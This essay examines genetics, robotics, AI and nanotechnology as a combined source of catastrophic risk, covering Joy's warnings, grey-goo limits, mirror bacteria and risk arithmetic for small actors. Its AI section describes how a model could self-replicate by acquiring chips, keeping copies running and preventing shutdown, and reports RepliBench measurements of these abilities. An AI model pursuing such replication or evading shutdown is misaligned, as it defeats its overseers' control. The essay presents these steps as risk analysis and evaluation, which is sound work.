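# Genetics, robotics, AI and nanotechnology (GRAIN) as a single frame for catastrophic risk

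## Where the grouping comes from and what it claims

GRAIN stands for genetics, robotics, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. It is one of a few acronyms that writers on the future have used since about 2000 for technologies they expect to merge and, in doing so, greatly change human life. Some of these writers also group the technologies as dangers. They argue, roughly, that the technologies can all copy themselves, that small groups of people could misuse them, and that progress in one speeds up progress in the others, so that together they pose humanity's largest risks of catastrophe.

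The argument is far better known than the acronym. Researchers who study catastrophic risk rarely use "GRAIN" and usually write "emerging technologies" or list the fields they mean. Their lists differ slightly.

### The four technologies and the two kinds of risk

Genetics here means reading DNA and, above all, changing it. Genetic engineering alters the genes of an existing organism. Synthetic biology goes further and designs biological parts, or whole microbes, that do not occur in nature. Robotics means building machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people need intelligence, such as understanding language, writing programs or planning. The fields overlap because AI can control a robot. But AI can also run without a robot, and some robots, such as a factory arm that repeats the same weld,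 need hardly any AI.

Nanotechnology is harder to define. The term means work on matter at the scale of the nanometre (a billionth of a metre, or a few atoms across), which covers both existing materials and a much more ambitious proposal. Industry already makes nanoscale materials, such as very fine powders and coatings, by fairly ordinary chemistry and engineering. The proposal, called molecular nanotechnology, is to build programmable machines that would make products atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler made it famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he called the machines "assemblers". The catastrophic scenarios mostly concern assemblers rather than existing nanoscale materials.

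A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does serious harm to humanity on a global scale. Existential risk is narrower, and *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* defines it as a risk that threatens humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Grant Wilson, in a paper on emerging technologies and international law, makes much the same distinction between "global catastrophic harm" and "existential harm". A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people and left the rest to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one. The difference matters for GRAIN because some authors have extinction in mind and others include much less severe harm.

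### GRAIN as protection against nature

The usual source for the acronym is *Our Molecular Future* (2002) by Douglas Mulhall, a technology journalist and specialist in sustainable development. Mulhall worried more about threats from nature than about the four technologies.

Much of the book surveys things to come. According to *OUR MOLECULAR FUTURE*, a Publishers Weekly review from the time of publication, Mulhall pictured a nearly cost-free fabricator on every desktop, able to make any three-dimensional object, and a new species of thinking, feeling and reproducing robots, "Robo sapiens", whose rights people would have to settle. His more pressing reason for urging readers to foster the technology was that he thought it the only way to combat massive earthquakes, asteroid collisions, and tsunamis large enough to flood the whole east coast of North America.

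Mitchell Howe, who reviewed Mulhall's book in 2004 and did not much like it, counted 10 of its 23 chapters on natural disasters. One scenario has a gigantic eruption in California, with earthquakes, tsunamis and a choking plume of dust. Self-replicating nanobots (robots of molecular size) feed on molecules in the crust, the oceans and the air, multiply by the trillions, and turn the eruption into a "dud".

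Mulhall made the same case in "Preparing for Armageddon: How We Can Survive Mega-Disasters", an article in a May–June issue of *The Futurist*. In a notice titled *Coping with our extreme environment*, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler started to prepare society for nanotechnology, quotes the sentence that spells out the acronym: technologies based on the four fields, "GRAIN for short", "will help us adapt to environmental extremes". The examples include rapid-escape vehicles, robotic work crews and "disaster-proof people". *A natureza ditará o futuro*, published by the Brazilian environmental news site ((o))eco, dates the writing of the article to 2001, so the acronym may be slightly older than the book.

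As ((o))eco summarises it, the article starts from the claim that nature's cycles include periodic ruptures, some violent enough to throw humanity back to a primitive way of life. Asteroids are the obvious example, but Mulhall also listed volcanic eruptions, chains of earthquakes, unexplained floods and changes in the sun. People could survive each of these if they prepared. In the hopeful scenario, they would immediately reoccupy the devastated land and replant it before anyone starved. This put environmentalists in what Mulhall called a horrible dilemma, because they would have to stop resisting technologies such as genetic engineering in order to protect their own species.

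The proposals varied in ambition. *New technologies vs. mega-disasters*, a brief report of what Mulhall told the World Future Society, describes transcontinental tunnels, built with super-strong nanotubes, that would double as evacuation corridors. Coast to Coast AM's *Nanotech in Leaps and Bounds* (2003), a page about a radio interview, mentions a tsunami warning system across the ocean floor. Mulhall conceded that the technologies were risky, but the page quotes him as saying that the reason to go ahead with them may be "to win the race against nature's next onslaught".

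Mulhall knew the literature on technological danger. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ranking of threats to human survival, but Howe complained that he had apparently failed to notice what was in it. The misuse of nanotechnology, which the book hardly discusses, was at the top of the list and natural calamities were at the very bottom. Earthquakes, volcanoes and tsunamis were not listed.

### Joy's warning

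The argument that these technologies are dangerous slightly predates Mulhall's book. In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and then its chief scientist. Joy (2000) grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as GNR, and counted intelligent machines as part of robotics.

The essay grew out of a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle at a technology conference and the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said that progress was accelerating and that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought such predictions were science fiction, and he was disturbed to hear them from someone whose forecasts he respected. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual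 Machines*, and one passage troubled Joy most.

The passage starts from the assumption that machines will come to do everything better than people can. People might then let the machines make the decisions, and gradually become so dependent on them that turning them off would amount to suicide. Or a small elite might keep control of the machines, in which case it would no longer need most of humanity. The reader doesn't learn until the next page that the author is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the bombings criminally insane, but could not dismiss the reasoning in the passage.

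Joy looked for reassurance and did not find it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written that superior robots would drive humans to extinction, much as northern mammals had displaced the marsupials of South America. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Nanotechnology had interested Joy in the 1980s, until physicists persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist he trusted told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. He now expected the breakthrough needed to build assemblers within about 20 years, and computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

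Joy begins by arguing that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots share a dangerous amplifying factor, which is that they can reproduce: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". He warned that genetic engineering could produce a "White Plague", a phrase he took from a Frank Herbert novel in which a bereaved molecular biologist releases a new disease. He also warned that nanotechnology could produce replicators that crowd out natural life (the "grey goo" problem), and that robotics could produce a competing species.

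Joy then compared GNR with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Governments had developed these technologies, mostly for military ends, whereas companies were developing GNR for profit. Joy thought that dangerous uses of GNR would require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. He coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for this threat, and most feared the power it would give to extreme individuals.

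He also expected the fields to combine. By 2030, he wrote, computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that power would join with new control over matter and a new understanding of genes. He had no estimate of his own for the odds of extinction, but he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, a self-described optimist, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". He thought defensive shields would be either unachievable or as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to guard against. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, a decision not to pursue certain technologies or lines of research.

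Joy and Mulhall wrote about nearly the same technologies within about two years of each other, and both expected machines that reproduce. Joy saw these machines as the threat, while Mulhall wanted to use them as a defence against an older threat.

### Five acronyms and what they leave out

Three more groupings date from the same few years. One is NBIC, which stands for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (the study of mind and brain). The US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on it in Washington on 3 and 4 December 2001, titled "Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance", and a report with the same title followed in 2002. The organisers thought that because all matter, living or not, consists of the same atoms and molecules, techniques for handling matter at the nanoscale could unite the other fields.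 NBIC also became a research funding programme.

ETC Group, an advocacy organisation critical of new technologies in the hands of governments and large companies, responded with a parody, *The Little BANG Theory*, which renamed the programme after the basic unit of each field: bits, atoms, neurons and genes. ETC Group feared that the merger would serve American military and economic dominance, disrupt trade and livelihoods in richer and poorer countries alike, and leave human health and security to a "convergent technocracy". Its complaint had little to do with runaway machines.

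GRIN comes from Joel Garreau, a *Washington Post* journalist, whose *Radical Evolution* (2005) is about what genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology will do to human beings. Garreau sorted possible futures into scenarios such as Heaven, Hell and Prevail, and made Joy the chief spokesman for the Hell scenario. Bostrom reviewed the book in Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind* and noted that the Hell chapter also included people with quite different worries, such as the bioethicist Leon Kass, who feared for human dignity more than for human survival.

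| Acronym | Author and year | Members | Purpose | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNR | Joy, 2000 | Genetics, nanotechnology, robotics | To warn of threats to human survival | AI as a separate member; cognitive science |
| NBIC | US National Science Foundation, 2001–2002 | Nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology, cognitive science | To promote research on improving human performance | Robotics; AI as a separate member |
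| GRAIN | Mulhall, 2002 | Genetics, robotics, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology | To promote defences against natural disasters | Cognitive science; computing other than AI |
| BANG | ETC Group, 2003 | Bits, atoms, neurons, genes | To criticise the NBIC programme | Robotics; AI as a separate member |
| GRIN | Garreau, 2005 | Genetics, robotics, information technology, nanotechnology | To explore the future of human nature | AI as a separate member; cognitive science |

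Genetics and nanotechnology appear in all five groupings, though sometimes under other names. Of the five, only GRAIN names AI separately, while the others include it under robotics, information technology or "bits". BRAIN, a later acronym from 2016, also names AI, along with biosynthetics, robotics, informatics and nanotechnology. None of the five includes nuclear weapons, which Joy used as his standard of comparison.

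Because GRAIN lists AI separately from robotics, the claim about self-replication has to hold for software as well. Joy considered programs that copy themselves across a network and thought them at worst a nuisance, because they could only disable machines or bring down a network service. He was alarmed by copying in the physical world, which a robot can do.

Lists without an acronym vary even more. Wilson treats bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI together, but does not list robotics separately. *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a 2014 report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, lists four technologies like GRAIN, but they are synthetic biology, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), distributed manufacturing and AI. It omits nanotechnology, although distributed manufacturing partly resembles Mulhall's desktop fabricators.

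### The argument in five premises

None of these authors set the risk argument out formally. Put together from their writings, chiefly Joy's, it runs as follows:

1. The technologies can self-replicate, or can produce things that do.
2. Individuals and small groups can use them, without large facilities or rare materials.
3. Progress in each technology speeds progress in the others.
4. They therefore pose the largest catastrophic risks.
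5. Researchers and governments should therefore study or restrain them together.

Joy comes closest to holding all five claims, though about GNR rather than GRAIN. The others hold some of them and sometimes reach the opposite conclusion.

Joy's argument relied most on self-replication, which he explained differently for each field. Genetic engineering uses the cell's own copying machinery, and nanotechnology's assemblers could build more assemblers. Once an intelligent robot existed, he argued, it would be a small step to one that makes improved copies of itself. Mulhall also accepted the premise of self-replication, since his defence against the Californian eruption depends on it.

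The claim about small groups also comes from Joy. Howe used a version of it against Mulhall, arguing that if self-replicating nanotechnology were commonplace, far too many people could put a careless or malicious flaw into a design. Mulhall expected powerful tools to spread to every household. He associated this with abundance, and Coast to Coast AM reports that he worried the economy might one day produce too much.

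The third premise has the widest support, and enthusiasts and critics come closest to agreeing on it, but they differ on which technology drives the others. Scientific American describes Garreau's "Curve" as exponential improvement in information technology that spills over into genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. The NBIC organisers started from the nanoscale instead, which is why ETC Group called their theory a coup by "atomtechnologists" and not a convergence of equals. In Mulhall's account, which mixes the two, nanotechnology and robotics shrink computers to the nanometre scale and multiply their power, and genetics, robotics and AI converge as a result, according to Simon & Schuster's description of his book. Joy wrote of computing, physical science and genetics combining, without saying that any one of them drives the others.

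Support for the fourth premise is less uniform than its wording suggests. Joy thought GNR posed a different kind of threat from earlier technologies, with a potential for evil well beyond that of weapons of mass destruction, but he did not rank the individual risks. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), named nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of unprecedented risk, alongside the familiar danger of nuclear war. Wilson considered the possible harm enormous but its probability relatively low. Mulhall rejected the premise outright because he thought the most pressing threats came from nature.

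The fifth premise can mean several things, from joint study to a ban. Joy wanted relinquishment, with inspections on a scale that no treaty had yet attempted. ETC Group wanted the United Nations to set up an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies, which would assess technologies without necessarily stopping any. Wilson looks to international law to reduce the risks from bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* makes an even looser proposal for adaptable institutions and a regulatory vocabulary suited to dangers of this size. Mulhall also wanted people to consider his four technologies together, but in order to develop them faster.

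## Self-replication as the common danger

Joy's contrast between a bomb, which goes off once, and a machine that copies itself is largely about materials. Doing twice as much damage with nuclear weapons requires twice the uranium or plutonium. If a weapon can copy itself, the damage doesn't depend on how much material its maker started with, because the copies make further copies from the material around them.

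The idea predates 2000. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) credits one of the earliest warnings to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said in a 1972 lecture that people would probably learn to build self-reproducing machines in the following century. Joy came to the idea partly through his work on computer networks, where a message can set off a flood of further messages. He also cited the discovery that a fairly small molecule, made of 32 amino acids, can speed up its own formation. He thought self-replication might be more basic, and harder to control, than anyone had realised.

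Nuclear bombs also rely on a runaway process, so they differ less from self-replicating technologies than they seem to. Each splitting atom releases particles that split more atoms, and the reaction stays inside the bomb because only the bomb contains the fuel. Joy recounts that the physicists preparing the first atomic test worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and the physicist Edward Teller said he later ruled it out altogether. Replicators require the same sort of calculation, to determine whether the copying would continue in the open and, if so, what would stop it.

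### Growth by doubling

If every copy makes another copy in a fixed time, the number of copies after time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the number at the start and T is the doubling time.

In a passage from *Engines of Creation* that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler describes a microscopic machine floating in a bottle of chemicals. It has robot arms, a small computer and a tape of instructions. Drexler allowed it a billion atoms, which he considered generous, and assumed that it could place a million atoms per second. At that rate it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium in good conditions.

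If each machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, there is time for 36 doublings in ten hours, and one machine becomes about 69 billion (2^36). If only the original machine could make copies, it would have made 36.

People could easily overlook such growth because the machines weigh so little at first. If the atoms are mostly carbon, all 69 billion together weigh little more than a milligram. About eight hours later they weigh a tonne. They would outweigh the Earth before the end of the second day, but Drexler pointed out that the bottle would have run dry long before then.

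T is constant in the formula, but in practice it lengthens as food, space or another resource runs short, and eventually growth stops. The danger of a replicator therefore depends on how much harm it can do before growth stops.

### Grey goo and its limits

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, examined the worst case within weeks of Joy's essay. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he examined how fast tiny machines could convert everything alive into copies of themselves. He preferred to call this grey goo scenario "global ecophagy", the eating of the living environment.

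Freitas put the smallest plausible replicator at about 70 million atoms and its copying time at perhaps 100 seconds. All living things together contain about 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon. If the population doubled every 100 seconds, one machine and its copies would use up that carbon in around 109 doublings, or three hours. Freitas's own estimate was a little over two hours because he assumed that half-finished machines could start work.

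He then considered what would slow the machines down. They could not run on ordinary rock, because nanomachine designs need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre and the rock's natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt. They would instead consume living matter, which provides both energy and carbon. Some ingredients are scarce even in living matter. The designs of the time used so much sulphur, for example, that gathering it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

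Distance would also slow the spread of self-replicating machines, though mainly after an accidental release. Machines drifting on the wind from one place would take about a month to cover the globe, but only 40 minutes if someone deliberately released them at a million evenly spaced sites.

The tightest limit is waste heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules. By his figures, the last doubling alone would give off about as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface in a month. If the machines released that heat within hours, they would burn or boil their food. Freitas took warming of about 4 °C to be roughly the level that climate scientists would notice at once. To keep the warming to that level, the machines would have to spread the work over about 20 months.

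The heat limit would take effect early. One of his examples assumes that the machines can warm the planet to an average of no more than 27 °C. They multiply freely for less than three hours, until they weigh 50 million tonnes and have used only 0.001 percent of all living matter. The limit then slows them, and the last 17 or so doublings take about seven months.

These figures depend heavily on how efficient the machines are. Drexler had suggested that molecular manufacturing might in theory waste only a thousandth as much energy, in which case the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling any water. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. He also noted that plants, after eons of evolution, use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, so his assumption of 100 megajoules per kilogram does not look too pessimistic about the machines' efficiency.

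The bigger weakness is that heat only gives defenders time. Twenty months of warning helps if somebody can use it, and Freitas relied on defensive nanorobots that do not exist either. One of his variants, airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, would give much less warning. They would eventually shade one another, which would end their exponential growth, but only three and a half hours would pass between dimming the sun by 1 percent and blotting it out. Sensitive dust monitors might catch them earlier. He also considered machines that multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start destroying, and conceded that defenders would have lost most of their advantages by the second stage.

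Freitas did not expect any of this to happen by accident, because a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would take a long and deliberate effort to design. He nevertheless recommended an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves, with exemptions for biology and software simulations. He also wanted satellite monitoring for unexplained heat and a long-term research programme on defences.

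Joy objected to the proposed defences later that year. Freitas and Merkle replied that defences should be feasible, though they would take significant effort. They thought trying to give up molecular nanotechnology altogether would be worse, because the attempt would fail and mostly slow down the responsible people working on defence.

### Factories without free-living replicators

In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that making useful products at the nanoscale does not require a free-living replicator.

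They proposed a desktop factory in which specialised machines stay fixed in place and conveyors carry parts between them. The factory depends on an outside supply of prepared chemicals, power and instructions. It could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still grow by doubling, but no single machine in it could copy itself, move around or feed on natural materials. A machine that lives in the wild would have to fit the whole factory into a microscopic body, along with the equipment to find and digest food. Drexler (2004), in the newspaper article *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called systems that do not replicate themselves simpler and more efficient.

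If Phoenix and Drexler are right, Joy failed to separate exponential growth in productive capacity from copying in the open environment, and engineers can build the former without the latter. Growth in productive capacity has obvious commercial value, but copying in the open environment has hardly any, so an ordinary business would have no reason to risk it. A laboratory accident with a desktop factory also could not turn into grey goo.

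Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone might deliberately build a runaway replicator to cause destruction, though with great difficulty, and they wanted to prohibit anything resembling one. They worried more about ordinary weapons that nanofactories could produce in huge numbers. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from such strategic questions, and said in 2004 that he wished he had never used the term. These dangers all depend on molecular nanotechnology being feasible, which many scientists doubt.

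### Organisms and mirror bacteria

Living things are the only case in which nobody has to invent self-replication. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes. If they kept doubling at that rate, the descendants of a single bacterium could outweigh the Earth within two days. This has not happened in billions of years because bacteria run out of food or get too hot or too dry, and because other organisms eat them.

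Epidemics involve copying at two levels. A microbe multiplies inside a patient, and the infection passes from one patient to others. The spread between people depends on two numbers. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each patient infects. The generation time, g, is the average time between one infection and the next in the chain. The doubling time is roughly

T = g × ln 2 / ln R

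Suppose each infected person infects an average of R others, five days later. If R is 2, cases double every five days, and if R is 1.2, they double only every 19 days. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, however fast the microbe divides inside each patient. R falls as people become immune or avoid one another. An outbreak that starts with an R of 4 stops growing once three-quarters of the population is immune, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

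To be a global threat, an engineered microbe would have to escape the things that normally hold microbes back, as well as reproduce. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that one hypothetical kind might escape them.

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life uses the same form for its DNA and the same form for its proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that immune systems might largely fail to recognise such a cell, and that the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had at first doubted the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They concluded that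 nobody should create them unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe.

Scientists have not yet assembled a living cell from its parts, in either natural or mirror form. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

Some scientists think the warning overstates the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington said that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Another scientist, Dr. Perrin, complained that the warning had said too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs that already exist, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025).

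Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, agree with Ellington that mirror bacteria would probably grow slowly, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and a population grows whenever births outnumber deaths. Viruses and predators can kill ordinary bacteria as quickly as they divide, but if almost nothing killed mirror bacteria, they could spread even while dividing slowly.

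They concede that some immune defences do not depend on handedness and would still work. These might partly make up for the impaired ones if they act in parallel, but if each part of the immune system has to wait for a signal from the one before, a single failure could disable the rest. The nearest human comparison is people born with certain defects in just one part of the system, who suffer severe infections from early life. Despite aggressive treatment, 40 percent or more die. Cooper and Sweere expect at least two existing classes of antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria, but antibiotics usually need the immune system's help to clear an infection.

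Cooper and Sweere's answer to Ellington seems stronger than their answer to Perrin, because slow growth clearly does not rule out spread, whereas nobody knows how much of the immune response would still work. Neither author is neutral. Cooper signed the original warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, a later article, notes that most discussion so far has concentrated on the dangers, and that it is still uncertain how mirror bacteria would behave in laboratories and clinics. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty without making mirror bacteria, for instance by testing how ordinary bacteria grow on mirror-image nutrients.

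### Computer programs and AI models

Programs can copy themselves faster than any living thing. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer at first doubled the number of computers it had infected about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had infected most vulnerable machines and clogged the networks it used to spread. Slammer fits Joy's description of such programs fairly well because it did no direct physical damage, though it disrupted cash machines and some airline flights.

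An AI model is harder to spread than a computer worm. Its files are very large, and a copy achieves little without powerful chips to run on, which are expensive and belong to somebody. To multiply, an AI system would have to gain access to more chips, keep its copies running and prevent people from shutting them down. Its doubling time would depend mostly on how quickly one running copy could obtain enough computing power to run another.

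The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how well models perform the separate parts of self-replication. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, 20 groups of tests that cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's files, setting up a copy and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave a success rate of 60 percent on its self-replication tests, up from 5 percent in 2023.

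The tests take place in controlled, simplified settings and mostly cover one step at a time, so a rate of 60 percent does not mean that a model has a 60 percent chance of escaping and spreading. If a model needed four independent steps and had a 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time, though it could try again after a failure. The tests also measure only ability, not whether a model would attempt this without instructions. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these rates probably understate what current ones can do.

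Nobody has published a measured doubling time for AI models spreading on their own. The number of suitable chips limits how far they could spread, and the chips' owners can switch the hardware off if they notice an unauthorized model in time. The limits on AI replication therefore depend partly on security and money, and they could weaken if models became cheaper to run or harder to detect.

### Robots and automated factories

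Joy thought it would be a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species. This seems to underestimate how hard manufacturing is. A robot that can assemble another robot still needs motors, batteries and chips, and someone or something has to mine the metals and make the parts, so a whole industrial system would have to copy itself.

Replicators can multiply only as fast as they can obtain their scarcest ingredient, a problem Freitas raised for nanomachines. For robots, that ingredient might be advanced chips, which come from a small number of very complex factories. If robots could make everything else but had to buy the chips, the chip supply would limit how fast they could multiply.

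Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated how fast robots and factories could multiply in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). It expects AI to direct human workers first, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. With roughly today's physical technology and AI doing all the mental work, the robots and their factories could double about once a year. Much later, nanotechnology might shorten the doubling time to days or weeks.

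These are estimates by analogy, since no such factory exists. Freitas and Merkle's older estimate is similar in scale. They wrote that a large self-copying factory might have to grow for two to 20 years before it made anything to sell, and that few investors would wait so long for equipment that might by then be obsolete. Nanoscale replicators could grow far faster. With Drexler's doubling time of 1,000 seconds, a millionfold increase would take 20 doublings, or less than six hours, although Freitas and Merkle allowed about two and a half days.

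A doubling time of one year is very fast for an economy. The world economy currently takes more than 20 years to double, whereas a million robots that doubled every year would become a billion in ten. Unlike with grey goo, people would see the mines, power stations and factories going up, and for at least the first few years they could cut off the robots' supplies. The danger would come from whoever controlled the robots, or from AI systems that controlled them against people's wishes.

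### How far it is one property

| Technology | What would copy itself | Doubling time | Main limits | Does it do so now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | A microbe, and the infection it causes | 15–20 minutes for the fastest bacteria; days or weeks for many epidemics | Food, predators, immunity | Yes |
| Robotics | An industrial system | About a year, by Forethought's estimate | Parts, materials, energy | No |
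| Artificial intelligence | A model and the software that runs it | Unknown | Chips, money, security | In parts, in tests |
| Nanotechnology | A free-living molecular machine | 100–1,000 seconds, on paper | Waste heat, scarce elements | No |

The same exponential formula describes all four technologies, but it also describes many other things, such as compound interest. Joy's first premise is true in the weak sense that each technology could produce something that copies itself. To cause a catastrophe, though, the copies would have to keep multiplying in the open, despite resistance, until they had done enormous harm. Only organisms are known to be able to do this. AI models may come close, though they would need hardware that people own. A robot economy would depend for years on supplies that people could interrupt. A molecular replicator is hypothetical and, if Phoenix and Drexler are right,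 unnecessary for molecular manufacturing.

The defences have little in common either. A satellite that monitors waste heat would not detect a new virus, and a vaccine cannot stop a self-replicating program. But one precaution applies to both nanotechnology and biology. Freitas, Phoenix and Drexler all wanted to prohibit machines that could replicate in the wild, and Adamala and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about mirror bacteria. Both proposed bans are far narrower than the relinquishment Joy proposed, because each covers a particular kind of replicator and would allow most related research to continue.

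## Whether small groups could cause a catastrophe

Even a replicator that could spread in the open would need someone to make or release it. Joy's second premise is that a government is no longer needed to do this. He expected knowledge-enabled mass destruction to require little beyond know-how. He remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

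Joy explained his reasons more fully to Casey Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000). He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were all becoming work that people do on computers, and that the barrier to entry would therefore become very low and finally disappear. He conceded that biologists still had to do laboratory experiments, so his premise depends on a forecast that computation will largely replace those experiments. He also said that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous result that nobody had foreseen, so the premise covers accidents as well as attacks.

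### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that N people or groups are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a chance p of causing one in a given year. The chance that a particular actor does not is 1 − p. If the actors are independent of one another, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk from 100 actors is about 0.1 percent a year. With 10,000 actors it is about 9.5 percent a year, and a catastrophe within ten years is more likely than not. The risk can grow this much just because more people gain access to a technology, even if nobody becomes more malicious or careless. This is why Bostrom later listed widely accessible destructive power among his types of civilisational vulnerability.

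When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, so a mistake about either has the same effect.

| Each actor's yearly chance | 100 actors | 10,000 actors | 1 million actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Nobody has measured p. No small group is known to have caused a global catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count, and 1 in 100,000 is just a round number. p is also an average. When a technology becomes easier to use, the newcomers are usually less skilled than the people who could already use it, so N can grow a lot while p falls.

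Independence is doubtful too, because all the actors face the same obstacles. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that no small group can cause a catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance that each of 10,000 actors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one each year. The average p is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is 6.3 percent instead of 9.5 percent, and the cumulative chance never exceeds 10 percent over any number of years. If the actors were independent, it would reach 63 percent after ten years. Dependence can also raise the risk. If one group succeeded and its method became known, imitators would have a better chance than before, unless governments clamped down first.

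Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate the inputs to a model of this kind. He looked only at "lone wolf" attacks, in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He estimated that about 89,000 people could do this, with a 90 percent range of 23,000 to 405,000. He assumed that about 0.3 in a million biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience would try in a given year, and a smaller share of other people. About one attack in five would then grow into an epidemic. His central estimate of the chance of such an epidemic was 0.15 percent a year, with a range of 0.02 to 1.4 percent.

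Dividing that risk by the 89,000 capable people gives each of them a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 60 million of causing a catastrophe. If the chance were instead the round number of 1 in 100,000, the same group would cause a catastrophe in 59 percent of years. So even a good count of capable people would be of little use for estimating the risk without an estimate of how many would try.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed Righetti's estimates and arrived at a similar figure, 0.1 percent. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but like Righetti, they had no successful attacks to learn from. Righetti's central estimate was that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, which would be a global catastrophe but far from extinction.

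A large number of weak actors may also matter less than a few strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological disaster as a chain of steps, all of which the perpetrator must complete. Suppose a strong actor succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time and a weak actor 50 percent of the time. Over ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about 35 percent of the time and the weak one 0.1 percent. Even with 100 weak actors for every strong one, a disaster would more likely come from a strong one. Over three steps, the figures are 73 and 12.5 percent, and at the same ratio the weak actors would cause far more disasters. Sandberg and Nelson found more generally that powerful actors are the more likely source when the chain is long, but that weaker ones can quickly overtake them as it gets shorter.

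Some specialists think the lone attacker gets too much attention. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the focus on individuals leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

### Skill, teamwork and Aum Shinrikyo

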